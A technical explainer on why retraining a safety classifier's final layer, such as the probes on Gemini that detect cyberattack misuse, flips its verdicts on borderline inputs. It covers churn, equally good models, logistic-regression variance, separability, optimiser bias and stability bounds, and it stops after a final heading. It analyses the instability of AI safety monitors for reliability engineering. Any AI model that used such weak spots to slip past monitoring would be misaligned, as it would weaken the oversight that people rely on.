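# Why Retraining a Safety Classifier's Final Layer Changes Its Borderline Decisions

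## What a classification head is and what changes when it is retrained

A safety classifier sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable so that a service can block a request, remove a post or pass the case to a person. Many classifiers have two parts. A large neural network turns the text into a list of numbers called features, and a much smaller trained layer, the classification head, turns the features into a single score. The classifier flags the text if the score is above a threshold. Training the head takes little compute, so developers retrain it when they collect new examples, revise their labelling policy or replace the large network. The new version often has nearly the same accuracy as the old one but gives the opposite verdict on some inputs, most of them close to the threshold. This can happen even when the features have not changed.

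### From text to verdict

Google DeepMind's misuse detectors for its Gemini language models have all of these parts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors for requests that would help with cyberattacks. One example input is a request to explain how the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax exploited a flaw in Apache Struts, a framework for web software. The request is harmless but hard to classify because it looks much like an attack query.

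Gemini first splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As it processes them it computes, at each of its layers, a vector of internal numbers (activations) for every token. The detector takes the vectors from one layer near the middle of the model, and these are the features. The head is a small classifier that the developers train on those vectors while Gemini's own weights stay fixed; the usual name for a head of this kind is a probe. In its simplest form it multiplies each token's vector $x_j$ by a learned weight vector $w$, averages the results over the $n$ tokens and adds a learned constant $b$:

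$$s = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

More complex probes first pass the activations through a small network or weight some tokens more than others, but they also output a single number.

The score $s$ is a logit. It can be any real number, and the function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. Kramár and colleagues compare this probability with a threshold $\tau$. Comparing the logit with $\ln(\tau/(1-\tau))$ gives the same decision, so a probability threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a logit threshold of 0, and 0.9 corresponds to about 2.2. If the probability is above the threshold, the service can intervene instead of letting Gemini continue its answer.

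Suppose the threshold is 0 and the Equifax question scores −0.2. It passes, and its margin, the distance between score and threshold, is 0.2. The developers then do another retraining run, meaning one complete training of the head, and the question scores +0.1. The detector now flags it. This change of verdict is called a flip, and it happened even though the probability only rose from 0.45 to 0.52. An attack prompt with a score of 6 could move by the same 0.3 and still be flagged. A borderline case is therefore an input whose margin is small compared with how far scores move between runs.

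### Frozen models, fine-tuned models and prompted models

Because Gemini's weights stay fixed, a given text has the same features before and after the developers retrain the probe. Any flip must come from the head or from the threshold. (If the developers replace Gemini itself with a newer version, the features change too, and the old head no longer fits them.)

In other detectors, the head is trained together with the network beneath it. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) further trained a RoBERTa-family language model to recognise toxic text 40 times, changing only the random seed. The seed determined the head's initial weights and the order of the training examples. The network underneath started from the same weights each time, but training changed it differently in each run. Two runs can therefore disagree because their heads differ,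 their features differ, or both, and counting flips cannot separate these causes. This kind of experiment gives weaker evidence about heads than about detectors as a whole.

A detector can also work without a head. The developers write a prompt that describes what to look for, append the text, and have a language model answer. Kramár and colleagues use Gemini models this way as a comparison for their probes. A program extracts the verdict directly from the model's reply, without a score or threshold. There is no head to retrain, but verdicts still change when someone edits the prompt or swaps the model, and sometimes from one call to the next, as explained below.

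### What can differ between two retraining runs

Training uses random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called the seed. The same seed produces the same sequence of numbers, and these determine the head's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Order matters because most training procedures go through the examples in small batches and adjust the weights after each batch. If the head uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step, the seed also determines which units are switched off. Not all of these effects apply to every head. For example, Kramár and colleagues use the whole training set at every step, so there is no batch order to vary, and their seeds matter through the initial weights. For each probe design, they train with 100 seeds and keep the probe with the lowest loss on validation data (examples set aside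 for such choices).

Two runs with the same seed can still differ because the order in which a computer adds floating-point numbers can change the sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a paper on image generators, cites an earlier finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the initial weights can lead to a vastly different trained network.

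Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) tested these causes separately in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. They trained an image classifier five times under each of several conditions and counted how often two of the resulting models disagreed. On CPUs, with nothing held constant, the models disagreed on 7.96% of test images. Using the same initial weights reduced this to 5.74%, using the same data order reduced it only to 7.87%, and using both reduced it to exactly zero. Average accuracy on CPUs stayed between 91.56% and 91.76%. On GPUs, the models still disagreed on 3.7% of images with both held constant, which shows that rounding alone can change verdicts. However, these were deep networks trained from scratch, in which a rounding difference can grow over thousands of steps, so the 3.7% is probably a poor guide to how often small heads trained on fixed features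 would disagree.

A retrained head can also differ because its training sample has changed, even if the seed has not. A team that retrains after a month of new traffic has different examples than before, and even without new traffic it could have happened to collect different ones. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) simulated this variation with bootstraps, which are new training sets drawn with replacement from the old one. They studied chemistry, but their set-up is similar to a head on a frozen model because fixed rules compute the features of each molecule or material, and only a small network on top learns. Across nine datasets, two networks trained on different bootstraps differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average and disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases. Averaging five networks that shared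 a bootstrap but had different initial weights did not reliably reduce the disagreement, which suggests that the data was the main cause. Two bootstraps have only about 40% of the original examples in common, so a routine update that keeps the old data and adds a little more should change the head less.

Labels can change while the texts stay the same. Cybersecurity experts labelled the Equifax question harmless for the Gemini probes, but similar questions might be labelled harmful under a stricter policy or by another expert. A head trained on the revised labels is trained to give different answers, so some of the changes in its decisions will be intended.

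Retraining can also change the threshold. Kramár and colleagues choose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and 5 for missed attacks. The result depends on the scores the head gives to the validation set, so each retraining run can produce a different threshold even under the same rule. The decision on an input can therefore flip if the threshold moves past its score, even when the score itself hasn't changed.

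### Sampling randomness is something else

Language models that generate text have a different source of randomness, which is also controlled by a seed. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and a program draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four language models of modest size, each under 20 combinations of temperature and sampling seed, and had another model label every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the label changed at least once, although no model was retrained between runs. Even at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most likely token, the label changed across seeds for 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts. Larsen attributes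 these changes to GPU arithmetic and inconsistency in the labelling model.

A classification head does not randomly sample its output, so running the same text through the same detector twice gives the same score, apart from rounding. Repeating the query therefore cannot show how the verdict depends on the training run, and averaging the repeated scores does not reduce that dependence. By contrast, a prompted language model used as a detector can give different verdicts on the same text from one call to the next, even when no one has changed the system.

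### Churn

The basic measure of change between two versions is churn, the share of inputs on which their verdicts differ. For two classifiers $h_A$ and $h_B$ and a set $S$ of inputs,

$$C(h_A,h_B)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf{1}\left[h_A(x_i)\neq h_B(x_i)\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula contains no correct answers, so a team can compute churn on unlabelled traffic (estimating it well in practice takes more care).

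*Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "churn" for the percentage of inputs on which two classifiers disagree, along with an example of how little their accuracies constrain it. Classifier A is right on 90% of inputs and classifier B on 91%. With only two possible verdicts, they disagree exactly where one is right and the other wrong. If both are wrong on $b$ percent of inputs, then A alone is wrong on $10-b$ percent and B alone on $9-b$ percent, so churn is $19-2b$ percent. Churn is 1% if all of B's errors are also A's ($b=9$), 19% if they share no errors ($b=0$), and 17.2% if their errors are statistically independent ($b=0.9$).

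By the same reasoning, churn is always at least the difference between the two error rates and at most their sum. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove the upper limit for any number of classes. Two very accurate versions of a detector therefore have low churn overall, but when attacks are rare, they can still disagree on a large share of the attacks. If one input in a thousand is an attack and the two versions disagree on 30% of the attacks, those flips add only 0.03 percentage points to churn.

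High churn also makes it harder to tell whether the new version is better. In the 1% case, B is right in every disagreement, and Cormier and colleagues calculate that labelling ten of them is enough to establish the improvement. In the 19% case, B is right in only ten of every nineteen disagreements, so establishing the improvement takes almost a thousand labels.

### Equally good models and ambiguity

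Churn compares two versions, but training could have produced many others. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose performance is within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of a baseline model's. A larger $\varepsilon$ includes more models, and there is no standard way to choose it.

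*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small example of how much equally accurate models can disagree. It has 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square, with one diagonal pair of corners labelled positive and the other negative. No straight line separates the labels, and the best linear classifiers get three corners right. There are four such classifiers, each wrong at a different corner. All four are 75% accurate, but any two disagree on 50 of the 100 points, and no point gets the same label from all four.

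Ambiguity captures that last fact. It is the share of inputs on which at least two models in the set $R$ disagree:

$$\alpha(R)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\;\max_{h,h'\in R}\mathbf{1}\left[h(x_i)\neq h'(x_i)\right]$$

In the example it is 100%, while churn is 50% for each pair. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) counts the inputs on which any two models in the set disagree, whereas Marx and colleagues count those on which some model disagrees with the baseline. For a detector with two verdicts, the two counts are equal if the baseline belongs to the set, because when two models disagree, one of them must also disagree with the baseline.

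Ambiguity has an awkward property: adding models can raise it and can never lower it. Take an input that each retraining run flags with probability 5%, independently of the other runs. Two runs disagree on it if one flags it and the other does not, which has probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. Among $m$ runs, the chance of at least one disagreement is

$$1-0.95^m-0.05^m$$

which is about 40% for ten runs and 83% for 35. The input is no less stable in the larger comparison, and the expected disagreement between any two runs is still 9.5%. An ambiguity figure means little without the number of models behind it, and this goes for the roughly 30% that Gomez and colleagues report for toxicity classifiers.

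### Why the usual error rates miss flips

Developers normally judge a detector by other measures. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs it misses. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half.

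Either error rate can stay the same while individual verdicts change, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. If the old head flags 10 out of 1,000 harmless inputs and the new head flags 10 different ones, both have a false positive rate of 1%, but 20 verdicts have changed. Teams often adjust the new threshold to keep the false positive rate the same. On the inputs they use for the adjustment, the number of harmless inputs newly flagged then equals the number newly released, whether that number is small or large.

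AUROC misses flips for a different reason: it depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. Adding 0.3 to every score leaves AUROC unchanged, but if the threshold stays the same, every input that scored less than 0.3 below it is now flagged. Two heads can also rank the inputs quite differently and have the same AUROC, because AUROC too is an average, taken over pairs of harmful and harmless inputs. Finding flips requires comparing the two heads' verdicts on each input.

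## Theory: why the head can move when its features do not

### One optimum on fixed data

Retraining does not change one kind of head, a linear one fit by logistic regression with an L2 penalty on a fixed set of examples. The averaging probe described above can be such a head. It multiplies every token's vector by the same $w$, so averaging the vectors first gives the same score, and each text then has a single feature vector $\phi$. If $\phi$ also contains a constant entry of 1, the weight on that entry replaces $b$, and the score is $w^\top\phi$.

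Write $y_i=+1$ for a harmful training example and $y_i=-1$ for a harmless one. Training on $m$ examples minimises

$$J(w)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\left(1+e^{-y_i w^\top\phi_i}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term is the logistic loss, which is small when the scores are large and have the right sign. The second is the L2 penalty, which grows with the length of the weight vector, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

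Suppose two different weight vectors, $w_A$ and $w_B$, both reached the lowest possible value $J^*$. The logistic loss is convex, so halfway between them it is no higher than the average of its two values. The squared length at the midpoint is strictly below the average. Together these give

$$J\left(\frac{w_A+w_B}{2}\right)\le J^*-\frac{\lambda}{4}\lVert w_A-w_B\rVert^2$$

If there were two optima, their midpoint would be better than either, which is a contradiction. The penalty grows without limit, so the optimum can't lie at infinity, and there is exactly one. The seed determines where training starts and what route it takes, but not where it ends.

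Rounding errors also shrink during training here, because each step of full-batch gradient descent with a small enough step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance between two runs by at most $1-2\eta\lambda$. Deep networks like those of Bhojanapalli and colleagues have no such guarantee.

All of this assumes that the run has converged. If the gradient of $J$ still has length $g$ when training stops, the weights are within $g/(2\lambda)$ of the optimum, so two such runs can differ in score by up to $\lVert\phi\rVert g/\lambda$. For a feature vector of length 1, $g=10^{-5}$ and $\lambda=0.01$, that is 0.001 logits. With $\lambda=10^{-6}$ it is 10 logits, and the bound is too loose to be useful even though the optimum is still unique. Training with small batches and a constant step size can also miss the optimum, because the weights keep jittering around it and where they end up depends on the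 data order.

### A new sample of data

A different training set has a different optimum. To see how far a score moves, let $w^*$ be the optimum for the whole population of texts and $\hat w$ the optimum for one sample. At $\hat w$ the gradient of the training objective is zero. At $w^*$ it is zero only on average, and in any particular sample it is off by some random amount. Dividing that amount by the curvature of the objective gives the approximate distance from $w^*$ to $\hat w$, and the variance of the score on an input $\phi$ follows:

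$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\hat w^\top\phi\right)\approx\phi^\top H^{-1}GH^{-1}\phi$$

$H$ is the curvature of the total objective $mJ$:

$$H=\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top+2\lambda m I$$

$p_i$ is the probability the head assigns to "harmful" for example $i$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $G$ is the covariance matrix of the total gradient across freshly drawn training sets. Each example contributes $(p_i-t_i)\phi_i$ to that gradient, with $t_i=1$ for harmful and 0 for harmless, so a team can estimate $G$ as $m$ times the covariance of these contributions across its training set. Statisticians call the expression a sandwich because $G$ sits between two copies of $H^{-1}$. If the logistic model is correct and there is no penalty, $G$ equals $H$ on average and the expression reduces to $\phi^\top H^{-1}\phi$, the textbook variance that *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional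 Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) takes as its starting point.

The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 for an example at probability 0.5 and about 0.01 at probability 0.99. Examples that the head classifies confidently therefore constrain its weights very little, so a training set with many easy cases constrains them less than its size suggests.

Directions matter even more. Take a unit direction $u$ in feature space that is uncorrelated with the others, let $q$ be the average squared component of the training features along it, and let $c$ be the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. If the logistic model is roughly right, the weight along $u$ has variance

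$$\frac{cq}{m\,(cq+2\lambda)^2}$$

Without a penalty this is $1/(mcq)$, which grows without limit as the coverage $q$ falls. The table shows this for 10,000 examples and $c=0.1$. The standard deviations are in logits, for an input one unit along the direction.

| Coverage $q$ | Standard deviation, no penalty | Standard deviation, $\lambda=0.001$ | Share of the weight left by the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
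| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 33% |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 5% |

With the penalty, the variation is greatest at intermediate coverage ($q=0.02$ in this example). It falls at lower coverage mainly because the penalty holds the weight near zero, so the head hardly uses the direction. If the direction carries a real sign of harm, the penalty suppresses that too.

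*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) reports the same pattern in a simpler model, a linear network trained with squared error on noisy data. After long training, the error due to noise along each direction is the noise variance divided by that direction's eigenvalue, which measures how much the training inputs vary along it. When the number of examples equals the number of weights, many eigenvalues are tiny but not zero, so overtraining does the most harm there, for example in a head with 4,000 features trained on 4,000 examples.

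The formula also shows how much a routine update should change the scores. When two heads are trained on independent samples, the difference between their scores has twice the variance of either score, so its standard deviation is 1.4 times as large. If the team instead keeps its $m$ examples and adds $k$ more from the same source, the old and new heads share most of their random error, and the variance of the change is only about $k/(m+k)$ of the old head's variance. Adding 1,000 examples to 10,000 gives a change whose standard deviation is 0.3 times the old head's.

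Changing the label of example $i$ from harmless to harmful moves the score of an input with features $\phi$ by roughly $\phi^\top H^{-1}\phi_i$. When a new policy relabels a hundred similar examples, the shifts all have the same sign and add up. A hundred shifts with random signs would mostly cancel, leaving about a tenth of that total.

### Near-duplicate features

Poorly covered directions are common because features are often strongly correlated. Suppose a detector uses two features, one for the vocabulary of software exploits and one for a request for working code. The two nearly always rise and fall together in the training data. Weights of (2, 0) and (0, 2) then fit the data about equally well, and both give an ordinary attack with feature values (1, 1) a score of 2.

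The Equifax question has some of the vocabulary but asks only for an explanation. If its cues are (0.5, −0.2), the weights (2, 0) give it a score of 1.0 and the weights (0, 2) give it −0.4. With a threshold of 0, the first head flags the question and the second lets it through, though no ordinary training example would have revealed a difference between them.

In the variance formula, the well-covered direction is the sum of the cues and the poorly covered one is their difference. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, each with both cues near 1 or both near −1, and the difference between the two cues has a standard deviation of 0.1. The labels follow the cues imperfectly, so $c$ is again 0.1. Without a penalty, the score on (1, 1) has a standard deviation of about 0.1 across fresh samples. The score on (0.5, −0.2) has a standard deviation of about 0.7, even though that input is less than half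 as long.

An L2 penalty breaks the tie by favouring the weights with the smallest squared length. Among pairs that add up to 2, that is (1, 1), with a squared length of 2, compared with 4 for (2, 0) or (0, 2). It scores the Equifax question at 0.3. If the cues were exact copies, any positive penalty would split the weight equally. With near-copies, small differences between the cues in a particular sample favour one or the other, and the penalty has to be strong enough to outweigh those differences.

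### When no finite optimum exists

Without a penalty, training may have no optimum to converge to. If some weight vector gives every training example a score with the correct sign, doubling the vector moves every score further from zero and lowers every term of the loss. Repeated doubling brings the loss closer to zero without reaching it, so the weights can grow forever. Statisticians call such classes separable and say that the maximum likelihood estimate, the weight vector with the lowest logistic loss, does not exist.

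If there are at least as many dimensions as examples and the feature vectors are linearly independent, the examples are linearly separable, as Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) show in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. This holds for any labels, even random ones. But separation often occurs with many more examples than dimensions. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) derives the threshold for Gaussian features. When the labels are balanced and independent of the features, the estimate almost surely exists if the ratio of dimensions to examples is below 1/2 and almost surely does not exist if the ratio is above it. If 90% of the labels belong to one class, the threshold drops to 0.255. In simulations with 4,000 examples at that imbalance, the estimate existed in every trial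 with a ratio below 0.24 and in none above 0.28.

A head that reads 4,096 features would therefore need about 8,200 examples to avoid separation with balanced random labels, and about 16,000 with a 90/10 split. Informative features raise the number needed, which grows without limit as the features come closer to predicting the labels perfectly. Safety training sets are often unbalanced, and their features are usually chosen because they separate the classes well, so separability is probably common for unpenalised probes. Real activations are not Gaussian, but a team can use linear programming to check whether its own training set is separable.

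A milder version can affect a head whose classes overlap. Suppose one feature is positive in a handful of harmful examples and zero in all others. Raising its weight always lowers the loss on those examples and doesn't change the loss on the rest, so that weight has no finite optimum. Albert and Anderson proved, in a theorem that Candès and Sur use, that the estimate exists only if every possible weight vector gets at least one example wrong and at least one right.

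Training still ends up somewhere, because someone stops it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) work out where it is heading in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Each step of gradient descent adds a combination of the training features, weighted by how badly the head still does on them. As the scores grow these contributions shrink exponentially, and soon only the examples with the smallest scores matter. For plain gradient descent with a small fixed step size, the weights after $t$ steps are

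$$w(t)=\hat w_{\mathrm{mm}}\ln t+\rho(t)$$

where $\hat w_{\mathrm{mm}}$ points in the maximum-margin direction, the one that keeps the closest training examples as far as possible from the boundary. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. (The word "margin" here refers to training examples and the boundary in feature space, a different quantity from the margin of a new input.)

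The logarithm makes this very slow. Going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles $\ln t$, so it roughly halves the remaining error in direction. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) confirms that a fixed step size gives a rate of $1/\ln t$. The training loss falls much faster, as $1/t$, so it can appear to have leveled off while the boundary is still turning.

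*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the weight vector's final direction as what matters, because the vector's length grows without limit.

That is enough for a threshold of 0, where only the sign of the score matters. Detectors often use other thresholds, for which the length that *From Approximation to Emergence* sets aside also matters. Once scores grow in proportion to $\ln t$, an input that scores 2.0 at step 1,000 scores about 2.7 at step 10,000. A detector with a probability threshold of 0.9, or 2.2 in logits, would flag the input at step 10,000 but not at step 1,000.

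### Starting weights, early stopping and the optimiser

Each step of plain gradient descent is a combination of training features, so it can't move the weights in any direction orthogonal to all of them. The components of the random starting weights $w(0)$ in those directions therefore don't change during training. Advani and Saxe call these directions the frozen subspace and note that the starting weights there can affect performance "even after arbitrarily long training".

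In the separable case, the frozen part of the weight vector contributes the same amount to an input's score throughout training, even though the rest of the vector keeps growing and the frozen part becomes a vanishing share of it. If $\phi_\perp$ is the part of a new input orthogonal to the training features, this contribution is $w(0)^\top\phi_\perp$ at every step. When the input lies close to the maximum-margin boundary, the growing part adds little to the score, so the constant can decide the score's sign.

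A rough estimate of the effect assumes 2,048 training examples, 4,096 features with values around 1, and starting weights with a standard deviation of 1/64. If the features spread evenly in all directions, half of a new input's squared length lies in the frozen subspace. The starting weights then contribute about 0.7 logits, and the logits from two seeds differ by about 1.0. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions, so the effect should usually be smaller. The effect is zero if the head starts from zero weights or if the training features span the whole space.

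Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, eventually removes the frozen part. *Minnorm training* (2018) tests a related method that also decays these weights, and the final test error was the same whatever the starting scale. Ordinary weight decay can be slow, though. With a step size of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, each step multiplies the frozen weights by 0.99999, so they keep 90% of their size after 10,000 steps and take about 460,000 steps to shrink to 1%. The penalised objective has a unique optimum, but a run of ordinary length never gets near it in these directions.

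Early stopping has a mixed effect. The solution that Advani and Saxe derive for squared error implies that a weight along a direction with eigenvalue $\mu$ varies between runs, after training time $t$, with variance

$$\sigma_0^2e^{-2\mu t/T}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\mu}\left(1-e^{-\mu t/T}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the starting weights, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of the noise in the labels, and $T$ a time constant set by the learning rate. Early on, the first term dominates and the head still carries its random start. Later that term fades and the second grows towards $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\mu$. Stopping early therefore keeps label noise out of the poorly covered directions but leaves seed noise in. Starting from zero weights removes the first term and makes early stopping much more attractive.

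Wu and colleagues analyse logistic regression trained by gradient descent from zero weights. They compare the weights at every possible stopping time with the optimal weights at every possible L2 penalty strength. Matching points on the two paths differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and in direction by at most 45 degrees. Early stopping therefore resembles an L2 penalty, but two classifiers whose weights are 45 degrees apart can still classify many inputs differently. They also prove that a well-timed stop gives calibrated probabilities, while training to convergence on separable data does not. However, their stopping time depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice.

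In practice, stopping rules use validation data, and reasonable rules can lead to different stopping points. In an image classifier that Soudry and colleagues trained, validation loss rose from 0.52 at epoch 50 to 1.18 at epoch 4,000, while validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The loss rose because the network's scores kept growing on the images it still misclassified. Stopping at the lowest loss would therefore produce a quite different version of the classifier than stopping at the lowest error in the same run.

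Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks, changes the direction that the weights approach. It divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's size, so at first all weights move at similar speeds. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam approaches the direction with the largest margin relative to the largest single weight, whereas gradient descent maximises the margin relative to the length of the whole weight vector. Suppose all harmful examples have features (3, 1) and all harmless ones (−3, −1). Starting from zero weights, gradient descent moves along (3, 1) and Adam along (1, 1). Both heads classify all the training data correctly, but the one trained with gradient descent gives a new input at (1, −2) a positive score and the one trained with Adam gives it a negative score.

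This result ignores a small constant $\epsilon$ that Adam adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that with $\epsilon$ in place, the head first comes close to Adam's usual direction and only much later turns towards the one that gradient descent finds. The time needed to reach a given margin of the kind that gradient descent maximizes grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$ when the learning rate falls as $1/\sqrt t$, and exponentially in $1/\epsilon$ when it falls as $1/t$. PyTorch's default $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$, so most real runs probably stop long before the turn. Batch size also matters. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step converges to the gradient-descent solution instead.

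Adam's rescaled steps are generally not combinations of training features, so they can change the weights in the frozen subspace. This does not remove the influence of the starting weights. Soudry and colleagues report a follow-up finding that for AdaGrad, a related method, the final direction can depend on both the starting point and the step size. Adding an L2 penalty to the loss restores a unique optimum, which any optimiser that converges will reach. The popular variant AdamW applies weight decay outside the rescaled gradient, so it may not converge to that optimum.

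### Nonlinear heads have many optima

The uniqueness argument relied on convexity, but the training loss is no longer convex when the head has a hidden layer. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different weight vector that computes the same scores. The midpoint of the two vectors usually computes different scores and fits the data worse. This kind of non-uniqueness is harmless because the verdicts are the same whichever vector training reaches.

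Other optima disagree about new inputs. Take the four-corner data from the example by Marx and colleagues, with positive labels at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative labels at the other two corners. A head with two hidden units can fit them in at least two ways:

$$s_1=|x_1+x_2|-1\qquad\qquad s_2=1-|x_1-x_2|$$

Both $s_1$ and $s_2$ give a score of 1 at the positive corners and −1 at the negative ones, so their training loss is identical. Their weights also have the same sizes, so an L2 penalty is equal for both. But at the centre of the square, $s_1$ is −1 and $s_2$ is +1. The starting weights determine which of the two a run is likely to find, and more training on the same data doesn't remove this difference.

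Soudry and colleagues note that nonlinear networks generally have many equivalent maximum-margin solutions, so gradient descent must have some further bias that selects among them. Their linear theory still applies to a network's last layer if everything below it stays fixed, as in a head whose hidden layer is random and untrained. Each seed then gives the last layer different features. Advani and Saxe show that there is again a frozen subspace if the hidden units outnumber the examples.

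Probes that learn to weight some tokens more than others are also nonlinear. Kramár and colleagues train each probe design with 100 seeds. If the design were a linear head with an L2 penalty, trained to convergence, all 100 seeds would produce the same probe. With a nonlinear design, different seeds can produce different probes, so two rounds of 100 seeds may select different functions even if each round picks the probe with the lowest validation loss.

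### The stability bound for regularised training

For penalised linear heads there is a guarantee that covers every input. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, call a training procedure uniformly stable with constant $\beta$ if removing any one training example changes the loss on any input by at most $\beta$. For training with an L2 penalty they prove

$$\beta\le\frac{\sigma^2\kappa^2}{2\lambda m}$$

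where $\kappa$ is the greatest length a feature vector can have and $\sigma$ the steepest slope of the loss as a function of the score, which is 1 for the logistic loss.

The proof compares the optimum with and without the removed example. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two weight vectors. Each vector is optimal for its own objective, and the objectives differ by a single example, so the penalty terms give

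$$2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\le\frac{\sigma}{\lambda m}\left|\Delta^\top\phi_i\right|\le\frac{\sigma\kappa}{\lambda m}\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

Dividing by $2\lVert\Delta\rVert$ shows that the weights change by at most $\sigma\kappa/(2\lambda m)$. Multiplying this bound by $\kappa$ bounds the change in any score, and multiplying again by $\sigma$ bounds the change in loss.

With features of length at most 1, $\lambda=0.001$ and 10,000 examples, removing one example moves any score by at most 0.05 logits, and replacing one moves it by at most 0.1. Replacing 100 examples could in principle move a score by 10 logits, but only if every replacement pushed that score in the same direction. Under the assumptions of the table above, with the same $\lambda$ and $m$, an entirely fresh sample moves the score of an input of length 1 with a standard deviation of at most about 0.11. The variance formula is more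 realistic for ordinary resampling, and the bound is more useful against a few badly chosen or malicious examples.

Bousquet and Elisseeff assume that training is deterministic, does not depend on the order of the examples and reaches the exact optimum. The loss must be convex with a bounded slope, and the features must have bounded length. The theorem therefore does not cover random seeds, unfinished runs or nonlinear heads with a trained hidden layer. They leave open whether the result holds with an unpenalised constant term. The bound goes to infinity as $\lambda$ goes to zero, which is consistent with the separable case, where no finite optimum exists.

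### Many features and no penalty

The variance formula assumes that examples greatly outnumber features, and it can underestimate the variance when they don't. Sur and Candès simulated unpenalised logistic regression with 4,000 examples and 800 features, a ratio considered adequate by common rules of thumb. For the coefficient of a feature that has no effect, the classical formula predicts a standard deviation of 2.66. The actual standard deviation across 10,000 simulated datasets was about 4.75, so the true variance was more than three times the predicted one.

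Their features each have a variance of 1/4,000, so a typical input has a squared length of 0.2. On such an input, the coefficient errors give the score a standard deviation of about 2.1 logits, while the classical formula predicts 1.2. For a detector whose threshold is near most of its scores, that is a large movement from resampling alone.

The coefficients were also too large, by a factor of 1.5 on average. This inflation is the same in every run of the same size, so it doesn't make those runs disagree, but it shrinks as the dataset grows. Their theory gives a factor of 1.5 at five examples per feature and 1.17 at ten. An input whose true logit is 2 would score about 3.0 on average with the smaller dataset and 2.3 with the larger one. A team that doubles its data and keeps its old threshold should expect high scores to come down, even if the traffic hasn't changed.

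These results assume independent Gaussian features (simulations with genotype-like features gave similar results), a correct logistic model, no penalty and overlapping classes. They do not carry over to separable data, where the estimate does not exist and, as *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points out, the corrections based on this theory fail. The exact factors should not be applied to a penalised probe on real activations. The direction of the error is still a useful warning, since a head with thousands of correlated features and only a few examples per feature is far from the conditions that justify the classical formula.

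### Unstable weights and unstable verdicts

Large differences between two weight vectors need not matter. The score of an input changes by $\phi^\top\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is again the difference in weights, and the average squared change over a body of traffic is

$$\Delta^\top\Sigma\,\Delta$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over that traffic. The weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at right angles to each other, yet they agree on every input whose cues are equal. If all traffic were like that, the expression would be zero. It grows when users start sending requests like the Equifax question, without any further change to either head. Comparing the weights of two versions, for example by the angle between them, is therefore a poor test of whether they behave alike. The answer depends on the inputs, and a validation set that resembles the training data will tend to leave out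 the directions in which the heads differ.

Small differences in weights do not guarantee equal verdicts. Bousquet and Elisseeff found that their definition of uniform stability was too strict for classification when the loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. The stability constant can then only be 0 or 1, and 0 would mean that training always returns the same classifier. They had to define stability through the score, but a score that moves 0.01 toward the threshold still changes the verdict if the margin is 0.005.

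## Theory: why verdicts change near the threshold

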